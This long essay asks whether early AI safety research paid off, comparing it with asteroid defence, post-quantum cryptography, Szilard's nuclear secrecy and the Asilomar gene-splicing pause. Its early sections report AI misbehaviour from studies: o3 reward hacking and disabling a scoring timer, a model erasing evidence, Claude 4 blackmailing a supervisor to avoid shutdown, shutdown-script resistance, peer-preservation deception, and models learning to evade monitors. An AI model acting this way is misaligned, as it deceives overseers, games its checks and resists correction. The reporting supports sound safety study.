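One of Alexander's examples was wireheading. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button thousands of times an hour to stimulate them and lose interest in everything else. Reinforcement learning trains an AI with a reward, a number that rises when the AI does well, so a capable enough AI might seize control of the number and neglect the task. Everitt and Hutter (2016) formalized this problem in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* and concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning does not work well for generally intelligent agents.

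Something close to this has happened. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model cheated on programming tests. Asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled the scoring system's timer. o3 cheated in 0.7% of attempts at one broad set of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring program for those.

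When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program was what the user intended, it answered "no" all ten times. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports similar behaviour in 2026, including an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use certain software and then added code to erase the evidence.

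*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, says that people long regarded reward hacking as a theoretical curiosity and that it is now a systemic risk. So the early warning was broadly right, but it was wrong about some important details. Alexander expected AIs at the level of a dog to be too weak to hack their rewards, and thought that even human-level AIs might be. Reward hacking instead appeared in systems that could do little harm with it, as people who preferred to wait had hoped. The mechanism is different too. METR points out that o3 receives no reward during these tests, so it is probably repeating habits that earned reward in training, which is a different problem from an AI that pursues reward for its own sake.

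An older paper, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), argued that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself, acquire resources, keep its goals from being changed and guard its measure of success against corruption. The last of these is nearly the opposite of wireheading. A government that consulted the early literature would have read both that AIs would corrupt their own scores and that they would protect those scores from corruption. The two predictions are for different designs, since Omohundro had in mind a machine that reasons about its goals like an ideal economic agent, but nobody in 2007 knew which design would come first.

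Omohundro's prediction about self-protection has a more mixed record. In an experiment Anthropic reported in 2025, its Claude 4 model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a larger test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models found a way to carry on between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

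Researchers at Google DeepMind then reran the test with three leading models and explained exactly how to shut down. The resistance disappeared, and it also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by something more capable. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted harder then, so the models had probably been trying to finish the maths. That still fits part of Omohundro's argument, in which an AI protects itself because it can't finish its task if somebody turns it off. He also defined his "drives" as tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and a clear instruction might count as doing so. But if one sentence is enough to stop the resistance, the danger is much smaller than his paper suggests.

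Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no serious harm, and that the argument from self-preservation is incomplete. Staying switched on helps an AI achieve almost any single goal, but an AI may have many goals, including respecting what people want, and a catastrophe would defeat most of them. Anyone who expects an AI to resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe has to explain why it would care so little about what the catastrophe destroys.

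According to *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, researchers at two Californian universities found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people to keep other AI systems from being shut down, without anyone telling them to. The early theory did not obviously predict this, since self-preservation does not explain why a model would protect a different one.

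There is less evidence on resource-seeking. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but not robust ones.

People would quite possibly have found reward hacking just as soon without the early papers. A program that cheats on its tests is useless to customers, so any company selling one has a reason to look for the problem. But a chatbot that might resist being turned off in some unusual situation sells just as well as one that would not. The early work probably made more difference there, because the arguments of 2008 to 2015 gave people who had read them a reason to test for shutdown resistance years before anything went wrong.

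### The theory of ideal agents

MIRI's main technical work in the mid-2010s was more abstract. Soares and Fallenstein set out its programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. One problem was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Another was "Vingean reflection", or how an AI can trust a successor that is cleverer than itself, so that it can't predict the successor's choices. Others were decision theory, tolerance of errors, and how to specify what the AI should value.

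MIRI chose these problems because it thought designers had to build safety in from the start. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he knew of no technique for getting a friendly AI out of a powerful machine "built of arbitrary stuff", and he thought it too optimistic to count on finding one. Luke Muehlhauser compared MIRI's approach to the way engineers plan for safety in autopilot software from the beginning.

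AI companies are now trying roughly the approach Yudkowsky was not counting on. They train an enormous neural network on text, without designing what goes on inside it, and then adjust its behaviour. He may still be right that this can't produce a safe superintelligence. But theorems about an agent with explicit beliefs and goals are hard to apply to such a network, because nobody can point to the part that holds its beliefs or goals. MIRI did make progress on its own terms. In 2016 it published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved statements, but the method is far too slow to use in practice, and no leading AI company trains its models with it.

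Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, have come to feel that their past alignment research failed. It may have failed because it came too early, when nobody knew what kind of machine to study, or because the problem is very hard. Their verdict is often taken as support for people who wanted to wait, but waiting would have helped only under the first explanation, since a very hard problem needed more time and more people. The history of AI since 2015 at least partly supports the first explanation, because the field went on to build a kind of machine that the research was not designed for.

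The most useful lasting result of this work may be its definition of a "corrigible" AI. In 2015 Soares and colleagues called an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive them, repairs its safety measures when they break, and preserves the programmers' control as it develops. Philosophers still work on the first condition. In 2024, for example, Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about it using an imagined agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely that someone will press it.

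Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 0. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it, so this choice is worth 5. If tampering with the button cuts the chance to 10%, tampering is worth 9. Thornley showed that, under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent that expects to do better if it stays on will always tamper. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering.

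Thorstad questions whether agents have to be like this. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference depends on whether somebody has asked, and an AI's might too. He also argues that worry about shutdown has produced remedies with a high "safety tax", meaning they make AI perform worse. If he is right, the early theory was worse than unused, because it led some later researchers towards such remedies for a problem that may be smaller than they thought.

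### Learning what people want

Another early idea was that an AI should work out what people value, because nobody can write it down. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a design that does this and also deals with wireheading. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses the plan it expects to produce the highest reward signal, and breaking into the sensor can produce a very high one. Dewey's agent uses its current estimate of what is valuable to judge the future that each plan would bring about. It gives breaking into the sensor a low score because it can foresee that the result would be a high reading and no useful work. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later account of MIRI's research, says that designers can try one defence after another against wireheading while the learner works against each, but that the problem vanishes when they switch to Dewey's kind of agent. The agent might still try to change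 what people want, to make them easier to satisfy.

Stuart Russell's laboratory at Berkeley developed a similar idea, in which the AI treats commands as evidence of what its owner really wants. Alexander's *Book Review* gives the example of an AI that starts turning its owner's dog into paperclips. When the owner reaches for the off switch, the AI takes this as evidence that it has misunderstood, and lets itself be turned off. To see why, suppose a robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance that it would do 20 worth of damage. Going ahead is worth 1 on average. Letting the owner stop it whenever the plan is bad avoids the damage and raises the average to 7. The robot in Thornley's theorem gains by disabling the switch because it is already sure of its goal.

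The remaining difficulty is knowing which possible desires a robot should consider. *Book Review* retells Russell's example of an owner who values a paperclip at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot can learn this preference only if it considers the possibility, but if it considers every possibility, it can't learn anything general. Russell admitted that no working system solved the problem.

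A simpler method related to these ideas, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now used almost everywhere. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers train a second network to predict these choices, then train the main model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, demonstrated the method in 2017 by teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

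The general idea of learning what people want clearly comes from the earlier work, but that work did not all come from people worried about superintelligence. Andrew Ng, for example, co-wrote a founding paper with Russell in 2000 on inferring a person's goals from behaviour. Modern developers also left out the part that Dewey and Russell cared about most, which was staying unsure about what people want. Once the second network is built, training treats its score as the goal, so an answer that merely scores well counts as a good one. METR warns that models may learn to convince the judge rather than do what the user wants.

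### Methods that had to wait

Human feedback also had to wait for systems whose output was worth judging. In 2005, no computer could write essays for people to compare. Interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, needed a network capable enough to be interesting. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies the internal features that make a model behave like a certain kind of character. It also reports that a model trained to cheat on programming tasks became more deceptive about its use of tools, though it scored 0% on the main test for broader misbehaviour.

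In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the network and its training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only question the model and failed. The result is real, but a fair objection is that searching training documents for a planted objective is easier than finding one that nobody planted.

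Another method relies on the fact that many modern models reason in something close to English before they answer, so people can read the reasoning. Nobody had much reason to expect this in 2005. METR wrote a prompt telling a model to score such reasoning for signs of cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries. METR's staff read the cases with the highest scores and found that o3 had been thinking about how to cheat. METR also warned that if developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

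These and the AI agents that now do some safety research themselves make up most of the practical methods in use, and nobody could have developed them before about 2015. Ord's nearsightedness was therefore a serious problem for inventing safety techniques early, but less of a problem for predicting failures, because a prediction can be useful without a detailed picture of the machine.

### The people who started early

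Much of the benefit of early work may have come from the people it recruited. In the summer of 2015, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, spent a lot of its time on AI risk. Attendees included Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of what individual parts of a neural network do and later helped found Anthropic; Amanda Askell, then a philosophy PhD student, who now shapes the character of Anthropic's models; and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal.

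Shlegeris went on to work at MIRI. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he describes dividing his time about equally between technical work and recruitment. He taught at workshops for computer scientists and ran a programme that paid people to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into safety research. He later founded Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to misbehave. None of this depended on MIRI's theorems being useful, so the research programme that MIRI's leaders consider a failure still helped to train people who went on to other work.

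*Timeline of AI safety* shows that institutions followed quickly. Russell's research centre at Berkeley opened in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read list of problems that people could study in existing systems, appeared the same year. Christiano's Alignment Research Center opened in 2021.

Some of this growth would have happened anyway. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that safety has become a very popular subject in ordinary computer science departments. ChatGPT surely explains more of that than anything written in 2010. Experienced people are harder to produce quickly. Alexander thought in 2015 that the field was short of intelligent people rather than money. A participant in *Survey of AI safety*, a 2026 forum discussion,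 similarly thinks the field most needs experienced people who can start and run organisations, and complains that its existing fellowships mostly act as internships for AI companies.

In January 2026, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed whether growth should have come before research, as Ord had advised. One thought the movement still lacked talent and power, and complained that it had several times drained people and money from projects that were growing well. Another wanted to copy the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over well-paid ones. A third favoured growth largely because people who expect AGI soon dominated the discussion more than she thought their forecasts deserved.

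Three comments under Ord's essay are very weak evidence, and the question was about the whole movement, which also works on poverty and animal welfare. In AI safety, careers like Shlegeris's suggest that growing the field was hard to separate from doing research, because people joined partly because there was research to join, even when it led nowhere.

### Did early concern speed up AI?

Some critics think the early worriers did harm by helping to start the race to build AGI. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* contrasts them with Leo Szilard, who at first kept his ideas about the chain reaction quiet and urged other physicists to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he thought Germany was building one. The essay argues that the AI worriers went straight to building, when it isn't obvious that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on training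 large language models, or wanted to.

There is a good deal of evidence that concern about the dangers of AI sped up its development. Two of DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that MIRI had organised under its former name. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who both spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, backed the founding of OpenAI in 2015. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, about 17 times what the world had spent on AI safety in 2014. Dario Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. So concern about AI helped to create or fund three of the leading companies. Some of the safety research also sped up development, because human feedback turned language models that were awkward to use into assistants that millions of people wanted.

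The opposing argument is that the most important advances came from elsewhere. The 2012 image-recognition result that revived neural networks had nothing to do with fear of superintelligence. In 2017, Google researchers trying to improve translation invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Google and several other companies had the money and commercial motive to build on it. There were also some attempts at restraint. Anthropic was privately testing a version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not start the public race itself. This achieved little, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

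I think early concern probably brought advanced AI somewhat closer, but nobody can say whether by six months or by five years. That lost time has to be weighed against the head start that early concern gave safety research. Suppose the safety field would otherwise have started in 2022 instead of 2014, and that it doubles in size every two years in either case. Bringing AGI forward by three years would leave the field about a third as large when AGI arrives, while starting eight years sooner would make it 16 times as large. The net effect is a field between five and six times as large. Early concern would have left the field smaller only if it brought AGI forward by more than eight years.

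This calculation overstates the benefit of early concern if a race makes companies careless, since a larger safety field does little for a company that won't wait for its results. It also groups together everything people did out of early concern, when most of the acceleration came from founding and funding AI companies. Someone in 2014 could have paid for research on reward hacking or trained a few dozen graduate students without starting a company. Human feedback is the exception, because it was safety research that worked and also made AI more profitable.

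## Did early preparation pay off against asteroids and quantum computers?

Nobody can yet say how much an early start on AI safety research helped, because the danger it was meant to address still lies ahead. People have also prepared for asteroid impacts and for quantum computers that could break most encryption. They did not know when either danger would arrive, but we know how long each step of the preparation took.

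### Finding the asteroids

In January 1992, at the request of Congress, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* proposed a systematic search for asteroids that could hit the Earth. Those more than about a kilometre across were the most dangerous, because the dust from an impact could ruin harvests all over the world. Astronomers were finding several Earth-crossing asteroids a month, and at that rate it would have taken more than a century to find nearly all of even the large ones. NASA's workshop wanted six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. They would find more than 90% of the large asteroids within two decades.

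The published summary of *The Spaceguard Survey* estimated that people would generally have at least several decades to act after finding an asteroid on a collision course. A comet from the outer solar system might give only a year's warning. Early discovery matters because a small push adds up. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by two centimetres a second, the asteroid will be about 6,300 kilometres from where it would have been ten years later, which is roughly the Earth's radius. After one year the difference is only about 630 kilometres. (The asteroid's orbit usually magnifies both figures.)

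David Morrison, the NASA scientist who had presented the plan to Congress, recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that it had very little support at first outside one congressional committee. NASA and Congress agreed on a goal only in 1998, which was to find 90% of the large asteroids by the end of 2008.

NASA reached the goal about two years late. JPL's *NASA Space Telescope Finds Fewer Asteroids Near Earth* (2011) reports that astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981 large asteroids, or 93%, and that none of the 911 would threaten the Earth in the next few centuries. The search had cost about $70 million. It was faster and cheaper than the 1992 plan, mainly because astronomers were able to use smaller telescopes than the six the workshop had proposed.

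The search for smaller asteroids has gone much worse. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but did not specify any funding. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) describes how this sidelined the work for years. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), astronomers had found 24% of these asteroids by September 2014 and about 45% by April 2025. At that rate of two percentage points a year, they would reach 90% in about 2048.

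A new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, should finish the survey sooner. NASA plans to launch it by June 2028 and expects it to finish in 10 to 12 years, which would be 18 to 20 years after the deadline. Funding shortages have delayed the launch by two years and raised the cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. In May 2025, NASA's planetary defense office had one full-time civil servant, with help from a contractor.

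Finding an asteroid is useful only if somebody can do something about it. On 26 September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened that orbit by 33 minutes. The Planetary Society's *Cost of the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission* puts the mission's cost at $324.5 million. Dimorphos is a loose pile of rubble, and the debris that flew off gave it an extra push. NASA does not yet know whether a crash would work as well on a more solid asteroid.

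| Step | Years | Time taken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first plan to an agreed goal | 1992–1998 | 6 years | little |
| Finding 90% of asteroids over 1 km | 1998–about 2010 | 12 years | about $70 million |
| From the first plan to a deflection test | 1992–2022 | 30 years | $324.5 million for the test |
| Finding 90% of asteroids over 140 m | 2005–about 2039 | about 34 years | $1.6 billion for the new telescope alone |

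The system had its first real alarm soon afterwards, when astronomers found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, in December 2024. According to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose as high as 3.1%. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first threat notice. By February 2025, observatories around the world had measured the orbit well enough to rule out an impact with the Earth. A 4% chance of hitting the Moon remained until observations with the James Webb Space Telescope ruled it out a year later.

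If the asteroid had been on course for a city, people would have had eight years' warning. DART took about five years from preliminary design to impact, so a similar mission would have been feasible but would have left only about three years for the push to take effect. The warning could easily have been shorter. Astronomers discovered 2019 OK, an asteroid that was probably larger, in July 2019, on the same day it passed the Earth well inside the Moon's orbit.

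### What the search was worth

The asteroid search produced knowledge rather than preventing an impact, because no large asteroid was on course to hit Earth. Big Think puts the estimated risk of an extinction-level impact at about one in 200 million a year before the search and less than one in 15 billion a year after it. The asteroids were as dangerous in 1992 as they are now, but nobody could have known how small the danger was without looking for them.

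In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated what the search was worth. They put the chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide would hit the Earth within a century at about one in 1.5 million. They assumed that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction and that early warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. On these figures, the search reduced the risk of extinction by about one in three billion, at a cost of $71 million.

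That is a tiny reduction, so its value depends almost entirely on how many people would otherwise live in the future. Thorstad quotes Greaves and MacAskill's result as fourteen cents per life saved. The figures in their June 2021 paper give about twenty cents if the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁸ (a billion billion), which allows for a very small chance that humanity will settle the solar system. If people stay on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives a century, the number falls to 10¹⁴ and the cost rises to about $2,000 per life.

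Thorstad objects that calculations like this treat surviving one catastrophe as if it secured the whole future. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would have to keep its total extinction risk below about two in a million every century. If the risk is instead 20% per century, the expected future is only about 40 billion lives. The table applies his correction to the asteroid search, using the $71 million cost throughout.

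| What the calculation counts | Lives at stake | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, with a small chance of settling space | 10¹⁸ | about 20 cents |
| Extinction, Earth only, no other dangers | 10¹⁴ | about $2,000 |
| Extinction, Earth only, other risks of 0.1% a century | 10¹³ | about $21,000 |
| Extinction, Earth only, other risks of 20% a century | 4 × 10¹⁰ | about $5.3 million |
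| Deaths from a 1–10 km asteroid, no extinction | 1.9 billion | about $3,700 |

The last row comes from Newberry (2021), *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, which also estimates the benefit without counting extinction. An asteroid between one and ten kilometres across had about a one in 5,000 chance of hitting the Earth within a century, and might have killed a quarter of the people alive. If early warning had a one in twenty chance of saving them, the search saved 19,000 lives on average. Newberry used a total cost of $600 million and got $31,600 per life. But most of that money came after NASA had found the large asteroids, so $71 million is the fairer figure, which gives about $3,700 per life. Newberry estimates that the best charities save a life for about $3,500.

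So the search was a reasonable use of money even for someone who does not care about the far future, and Thorstad's objection does not affect this part of the case. But the one-in-twenty figure is only a placeholder, and the answer changes in proportion to it.

Calculations with such large and small numbers are easy to get wrong. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad gives a cautious estimate of $7 per future life for the same search. The inputs he lists give about $42,000, or $7 if one leaves out the one in 6,000 chance of an impact. He still accepts that the search's long-term benefits may have outweighed those of anything else Congress could have spent the money on. Astronomers had good evidence of what impacts do, a long record of correct predictions, and a known way to search.

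### Replacing the world's encryption

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most messages and payments. One common system, RSA, uses a public number that is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting it requires the two primes. The product is commonly 617 digits long, and ordinary computers would take far too long to recover the primes from it with any published method.

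Shor turned this problem into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7, 4, 13, 1 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Now raise 7 to half of four, which gives 49, and look at the numbers on either side of it. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5. These are the two primes. (The method fails for some starting numbers, in which case one tries another.)

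For a 617-digit number, the pattern can be so long that no ordinary computer could step through it. A quantum computer can hold a combination of a huge number of powers and calculate all their remainders at once. Reading the result directly would give only one remainder, at random. Shor's algorithm first makes the possible results interfere, so that those that don't fit the pattern's length mostly cancel out. An ordinary computer can then work out the length from the results that are left. Much the same method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the main alternative to RSA.

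In 1994 nobody could build a quantum computer capable of breaking encryption, or knew when one would be built. But a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the machine exists. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, expressed this problem as a rule. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. If x + y is greater than z, it is already too late to protect everything.

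Suppose a hospital in 2016 must keep its records secret for 25 years (x), needs ten years to replace its encryption (y), and expects a quantum computer that can break the old encryption in 2045, 29 years away (z). Then x + y is 35, which is more than z. Records sent with the old encryption in 2026 must stay secret until 2051, but a spy could read them six years earlier. The hospital should have started by 2010. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, are less urgent because a forger needs the quantum computer when forging the signature. For signatures x is zero, so the hospital could start as late as 2035.

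The ordinary lead-time rule counts only y, so Mosca's rule gives an earlier deadline whenever data must stay secret for a long time. Applying his rule also required estimating when the machine would arrive, which was as uncertain as the date of AGI. In 2015 Mosca gave a one in seven chance that somebody would be able to break 2,048-bit RSA by 2026, and even odds by 2031. With 2026 almost over, nobody has announced a quantum computer that can do it. This is consistent with his forecast, which gave a six in seven chance that it would not happen by then.

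In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, called for replacements for the cryptography that quantum computers could break. It received 82 proposals and spent years inviting mathematicians to attack them, which they could do with pencils and ordinary computers. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to break the smallest version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour. The idea behind SIKE had survived eleven years of study, so a government in a hurry might have adopted it.

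NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, eight years after its call for proposals and thirty years after Shor's discovery. The main one, for exchanging secret keys, builds on a mathematical problem that Oded Regev introduced in 2005, long before any government had a deadline. Regev and other academics had thus done much of the groundwork cheaply before NIST needed it.

Replacing the old encryption will take longer than choosing the new algorithms. In November 2024 NIST proposed to discourage 2,048-bit RSA and other encryption of similar strength after 2030, and to forbid all RSA and elliptic-curve encryption after 2035. The White House has estimated that moving federal systems, excluding national security systems, will cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Web browsers have moved fastest, because a few companies can update them for everyone. By October 2025 more than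 half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, used quantum-resistant key exchange, but hardly any websites had changed their digital signatures.

It is too early to say whether this preparation paid off. The machine may take decades more, and somebody may still find a way to break the new standards. But the estimated size of the machine has shrunk. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million quantum bits, the basic units of such a computer. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google lowered the estimate to less than a million. If NIST had waited until 2024 to issue its call for proposals and then worked at the same pace, the standards would have come out in 2032 and the eleven-year replacement would have lasted until 2043.

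### How much carries over to AGI

Both dangers were much better understood than AGI. Astronomers can use an asteroid's mass and speed to calculate the energy of its impact, and Shor showed exactly how a quantum computer would break RSA before anyone had built a useful one. In 2014 nobody could describe a future AGI in comparable detail.

People could also test their defences in advance. NASA practised on Dimorphos, an asteroid that threatened nobody, and mathematicians broke the post-quantum schemes Rainbow and SIKE before anyone depended on them. Safety researchers can test a method on today's AI, but a stronger system may behave differently, or may recognise the test and fake a good result.

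AI safety also lacks an agreed measure of progress. NASA could tell Congress that it had found 93% of the large asteroids, so everyone knew what was left to do, but nobody can say what percentage of the alignment problem researchers have solved. Thorstad adds that attempts to reduce the risk from AI can backfire, citing as an example the money that people worried about AI put into OpenAI. Asteroid defence carries some of this risk too, since a method for pushing an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it.

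These differences weaken any argument that early AI safety research must have been worthwhile because the asteroid search was, but they do not suggest that AI safety needs less time. Astronomers knew what they were looking for and how to find it, yet their search for large asteroids still took 12 years. Cryptographers needed eight years to choose new standards and have allowed about eleven more to replace the old ones. Some AI safety measures may spread quickly, as the new encryption did in browsers, because software companies can change a model much faster than a government can launch a telescope. But AI safety was a vaguer problem and researchers were starting from almost nothing, so anyone who expected to solve it in less than a decade would have needed a good reason.

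In both cases, the cheap early work also came well before the expensive work. Regev needed only a university salary, and the search for large asteroids cost less than a quarter as much as DART. Nobody had to decide in 1992 whether to pay for a deflection mission, or in 2005 whether to replace every encrypted system in the American government. Someone in 2014 could likewise have funded a few dozen AI safety researchers without committing anyone to pay for whatever they recommended.

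Governments searched for large asteroids even though the chance of one hitting the Earth within twenty years was only about one in 25,000. Even a sceptic who gave AGI only a 5% chance of arriving by 2034, and accepted the most-cited AI researchers' 8% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, would have put the combined chance at one in 250. Yet the asteroid search cost more than $4 million a year on average, while the world spent about $1.75 million on AI safety in 2014. The search was more certain to achieve something. That might justify spending less on a danger a hundred times as likely, but only if AI safety research was very unlikely to help.

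## What did early caution achieve with other dangerous technologies?

Unlike astronomers searching for asteroids, the researchers who could delay or restrain AGI are often the people creating it. Physicists and biologists have been in the same position several times since the 1930s, and some tried to prevent harm from technologies that they or their colleagues were creating.

### Szilard's patent and the secrecy campaign

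When Leo Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934, he asked the British government to keep the patent secret, under a law that let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown. It stayed secret until 1949. Weart thinks Szilard wanted some control over how others used his work. Katja Grace interviewed the historian Alex Wellerstein in 2014 (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*), and he thinks Szilard wanted officials to pay for research. The patent neither hid nuclear technology nor brought it to the attention of the military, and MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilard, says it is unclear which of these he intended.

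Wellerstein argues on his blog, Restricted Data, that officials were right to ignore Szilard's patent at the time because it was so speculative. The patent's main benefit was that Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years when he heard about fission in January 1939, so he saw at once what to check. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris checked the same thing and published first, so his head start gained Szilard little in physics.

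Early caution helped Leo Szilard more with policy. In 1935 he had suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists disliked secrecy and suspected him of wanting to make money from his patents. In 1939 he proposed almost the same plan, and this time he could point to a real danger.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might need to stop publishing, and said he would send a cable if his American colleagues agreed on anything. They did not agree until the end of March. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", but he later accepted a delay because most of the group wanted one. Szilard and his friends also won over Niels Bohr, a rival team in Washington and two leading British physicists. Under the plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals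 to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them.

The French had heard nothing for weeks, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and published their first result. When the cable came, they replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington team's work. But that team had seen something different and harmless, and had promised to keep quiet in future. The French also doubted that everyone would respect a pact proposed by two refugees, and feared losing credit and funding to their rivals. They then published the neutron estimate that alarmed the British and German governments. Weart judges that the campaign came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously".

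Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded several other physicists to withhold theirs. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide a measurement of how carbon behaves in a reactor, but a senior colleague took Szilard's side. That June, two Berkeley physicists published a sensitive result without realising why it mattered. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to let a committee see papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government help.

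The carbon measurement may have been the most important of these secrets. Later in 1940, German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong, and switched to a much scarcer material that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI more cautiously concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average but may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The secrecy also had a drawback for the Allies, since British and French scientists continued to think carbon was an unlikely choice.

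Szilard also helped to write the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Wellerstein thinks the letter made little difference to when America built the bomb. It led to a small committee that paid for experiments, but the decision to build a bomb grew out of a British report of 1941.

The physicists who set up the secrecy system expected it to be temporary, but by 1943 it had grown into military secrecy, much of which outlasted the war. Szilard and Bohr foresaw a nuclear arms race, as did Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime research. In September 1945, four years before the first Soviet test, Bush urged President Truman to seek international control of the bomb. Governments seriously considered the idea but gave it up as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

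### The pause in gene splicing

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but gave up the experiment after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected. The next year Herbert Boyer described a method that made such work far easier, and many biologists became excited and worried. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to stop certain experiments until a conference could assess the risks.

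Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that everyone complied with the pause, including scientists who disagreed with it. The conference, held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, ended the pause and recommended safety rules, which set stricter precautions for riskier experiments and ruled out a few for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

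The danger turned out to be "close to non-existent", and the authorities relaxed the rules as evidence came in. The pause could still have been reasonable, just as fire insurance can be reasonable even if the house never burns. Grace notes that the scientists who urged caution did not necessarily think harm was likely. Scientists still disagree about whether they should have known better in 1975.

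Many researchers had moved into the subject from other fields without learning how to handle microbes. One clear benefit of the Asilomar rules was that they forced these researchers to learn. Berg considers this one of Asilomar's most important results.

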